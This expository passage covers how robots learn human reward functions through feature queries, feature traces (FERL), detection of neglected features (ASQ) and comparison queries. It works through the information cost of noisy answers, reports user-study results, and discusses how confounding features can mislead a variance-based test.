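Suppose a robot has ten candidate features, any of which may matter, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of relevant features. If all ten features always vary together in the demonstrations, every set except the empty one fits equally well, however many demonstrations the teacher gives. Ten reliable yes-or-no answers, one per feature, would identify the correct set, and at Simon's pace that would take less than three minutes.

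Wrong answers raise the cost. If a person answers wrongly 10% of the time, each answer carries

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

instead of one bit. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely sets takes 10 bits, so the robot needs at least about 10 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 19 answers. Simple ways of asking need more than this. If the robot asks about each feature once, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If it asks three times and goes with the majority, the chance rises to 75%, but that takes 30 questions.

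Repeating a question works only if the errors in the answers are independent. A person who has misunderstood the question, or is mistaken about their own reasons, will probably give the same wrong answer each time. People may also lose patience. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites evidence that people dislike constant questions, although *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010) found that people thought a robot was more intelligent and easier to teach when it asked questions.

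The calculation also assumes that the list includes every relevant feature. If it includes none, the person will answer "no" ten times, which at least shows that something is missing. If it includes only some, the answers will look complete. Even a correct set of features does not show how much each one matters. If two relevant features always vary together, the robot still has to learn how to balance them.

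### Asking why someone prefers one option

People often find it easier to choose between two behaviors than to demonstrate one. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a feature query to such comparisons. A person watches two short simulated drives, picks the better one, and says which feature most influenced the choice. The seven features include speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane.

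The learner assumes that people are more likely to name a feature if it has a large weight in their reward and differs a lot between the two options:

P(person names *f*) ∝ exp(β × weight of *f* × difference in *f*)

Here β measures how reliably the person answers. In the laptop and edge example, the preferred path stays 2 units farther from both than the other path does, so the choice alone cannot show whether the user cares about the laptop or the edge. With β = 1, a user who cares only about the laptop would answer "the laptop" 88% of the time, compared with 12% for a user who cares only about the edge. That answer therefore makes it about seven times as likely that the user cares only about the laptop as that they care only about the edge.

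In simulation, adding the feature query brought the learned reward closer to the true one, even when the simulated users made mistakes. Ten students also answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with feature queries. Basu and colleagues learned one reward from each set and had the students compare the resulting drives in ten new situations. The students chose the drive learned with feature queries 74% of the time.

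The two methods received the same number of comparisons, but adding feature queries to 20 comparisons yields up to 40 answers instead of 20. Naming one of seven features can also provide up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with one bit for choosing between two drives. The paper does not report how long the answers took, so the study shows that feature queries add information, but not how much they add per minute.

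The students did not seem to mind the extra work. On a seven-point scale, they rated feature queries 5.8 on average for usefulness and 6.3 for helping them compare the drives. An earlier pilot study with a few people is consistent with this. The researchers' estimates of reliability imply that when two drives' scores differ by 0.5, people would pick the better one 69% of the time without feature queries and 94% with them. Part of this improvement may come from the choice of drives, because the version with feature queries favored pairs that differed in only a few features.

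The students could also skip a feature query. In simulation, skipping uncertain answers improved learning. Surprisingly, learning got much worse if the robot also considered possible skips when choosing its questions.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) goes further by asking people for preferences on individual features and treating what they choose to mention as evidence of what matters. This makes better use of each answer, but as in Masked IRL, a feature someone forgets to mention is treated as irrelevant.

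### Teaching a feature that is not on the list

ALGAE fills gaps in the list by asking a language model for new features. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, have a person teach the missing feature by moving the robot. Their method, FERL, works as follows:

1. A person pushes the arm to correct it, and the robot estimates how well its existing features explain the correction.
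2. If they explain it poorly, the robot asks for feature traces. For each trace, the person starts where the feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, and moves the arm to where it is weak.
3. A network learns a score that falls along every trace, starts at about the same high value and ends at about the same low one.
4. The robot adds this score to its features and uses the original correction to set its weight.

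A trace provides many comparisons because every earlier position should score higher than every later one. The traces averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length gives 39 × 38 ÷ 2 = 741 pairs. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) report in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that four traces from an expert were enough for simple features such as height above the table, while more complicated features needed more.

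Twelve people with technical backgrounds tried the method in a simulator, where they dragged the arm with a mouse. Each gave ten practice traces and then ten for each of three features. The features learned from their traces were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on these features were more accurate than rewards learned directly from an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot. However, an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, and the researchers told participants which feature to teach. The results were less clear when the robot had to learn all its features from novices' traces.

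Participants generally rated the teaching as easy to understand. There was weaker evidence that they found it effortless, and several complained about the mouse. Bobu and colleagues do not report how long the traces took.

Feature traces can cause the same confusion they are meant to resolve. If the arm always rises as it moves away from the laptop, the network could learn height instead of distance, so the person has to start at different heights and move in different directions. Even with expert traces, the network learned misleading correlations when its input included both the gripper's orientation and the positions of the robot and objects. The researchers had to train it on one or the other, and an automatic procedure chose the right one about 85% of the time.

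### Asking about features that vary

The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, called ASQ, looks for features that the teacher has neglected. A teacher who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at very different distances, although the distance matters. ASQ treats this variation as a sign that the demonstrations leave the feature underspecified:

1. A language model removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task.
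2. The robot calculates how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares the result with simulated demonstrators who either pursue or ignore that feature.
3. It finds the set of neglected features that best explains the pattern and names them, for example by saying that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop.
4. The teacher gives more demonstrations that focus on those features.
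5. The robot learns the reward from all the demonstrations. It relies on the new ones for the named features and on the original ones for the rest.

The researchers first tested ASQ with a simulated arm carrying coffee. Simulated teachers gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more on request. ASQ recovered the reward faster than random feature requests did, and came close to a version given the neglected features. When one of the four features is neglected, a random request picks it a quarter of the time, so five requests yield 1.25 useful demonstrations on average. With four irrelevant objects added, ASQ did at least as well as random requests in every case.

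The simulated teachers followed the same model of attention that ASQ assumes, which favors it. A study with 12 people and a physical arm tested the explanations but not the detection of neglected features, because the researchers supplied the right feature each time. Participants guided the arm by hand after a general request, after watching the robot's own attempt, or after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, the learned reward changed by

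- −0.018 after a general request
- −0.016 after watching the robot
- +0.021 after hearing the feature's name

The last result was significantly better than the other two, but the gain was small and came mostly from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the robot weighted all features equally in the demonstrations that followed an explanation, the reward changed by −0.017. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly. So learning a specific feature from the new demonstrations mattered more than naming that feature to the teacher. In practice the two go together, because the robot can assume that a teacher focused on a feature only if it asked them to.

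Naming a feature also left the request somewhat ambiguous. When asked to focus on the distance to the laptop, some participants showed a safe working distance, while others kept as far away as possible. Workload did not differ significantly, at 25.6 out of 100 with the explanation and about 28 without it. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred the general request.

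### What variation cannot show

Variation is a good guide to what a teacher neglected only if the feature matters and nothing else kept it constant. Suppose that in the cup and bowl example, a laptop and an apple also lie along the way to the cup. The invented distances below are from the gripper to each object, at the moment of grasping for the cup and bowl and at the closest point for the other two:

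| Object | Distance in five demonstrations (cm) | Variance | Matters? | What the variance test suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.3 | Yes | Well taught, correctly |
| Laptop | 10, 30, 50, 20, 40 | 250 | Yes | Neglected, correctly |
| Apple | 35, 15, 45, 25, 5 | 250 | No | Neglected, wrongly |
| Bowl | 15, 15, 16, 14, 15 | 0.5 | No | Well taught, wrongly |

The distance to the apple varies as much as the distance to the laptop because the teacher does not care about the apple. ASQ relies on the language model to remove such features before the test. This works for features that hardly anyone cares about, but not when a user is unusually relaxed about their laptop. The robot would then ask that user for demonstrations focused on the laptop. If the user carried on as before, the distance would keep varying and the robot could learn that it doesn't matter. But a cooperative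 user might keep away from the laptop because the robot mentioned it, and teach a preference they don't have.

The user study did not test this case, because participants knew that all four features mattered. The researchers suggest that the robot could first name the uncertain features and ask whether they matter, which is an ordinary feature query. For the apple, an answer of "no" would save several demonstrations.

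The bowl is a harder case because it is a confounder. Its distance hardly varies, so ASQ treats it as something the teacher controlled and never asks about it. The language model might remove an ordinary bowl from the list, but it would probably keep a confounder that people often care about, such as a laptop when the user actually wants to avoid the table edge next to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* lists features that stay constant during training as one cause of underspecified rewards, but its test would count them as features the teacher has taught well.

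A robot looking for confounders would need a different reason to ask. It could search for features that explain the demonstrations equally well, such as the distances to the cup and the bowl, and ask which one matters. None of these studies planted a misleading cue and then changed it, so it is unknown how much asking questions reduces the drop in performance caused by confounding.

### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

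In October 2026 the same researchers replaced ASQ's extra demonstrations with comparisons in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). Their method sorts the features into three groups and sets the robot's starting beliefs for each. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, starts afresh on neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare pairs of paths that differ mainly in the neglected features, and can tell the person which feature to focus on.

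In simulation, these starting beliefs raised the reward by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that also chose informative pairs. Twelve people then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions. The new starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both worked best. The researchers again supplied the correct grouping of features.

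Explanations also lowered the workload of making comparisons from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Physical demand was 3.8, compared with 31.7 for people who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study, but overall workload was not significantly lower than in that study (17.4 against 24.2). Participants did not clearly prefer having explanations, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

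Focusing on one feature also has a downside for learning. In simulation with a single neglected feature, the reward improved quickly, then declined as the robot kept asking about that feature, because the answers didn't indicate how to balance it against the others.

Mistakes in the grouping are also hard to undo. If the robot wrongly treats a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards what it learned and needs several comparisons to recover. A confounder is likely to cause the opposite mistake, where the robot counts the bowl as well taught. The robot then starts out confident that the bowl matters and has little reason to ask about it. When it also tells the person to focus on the laptop, it assumes that the person's answers depend only on the laptop, so those answers cannot correct its belief about the bowl relative to the cup.
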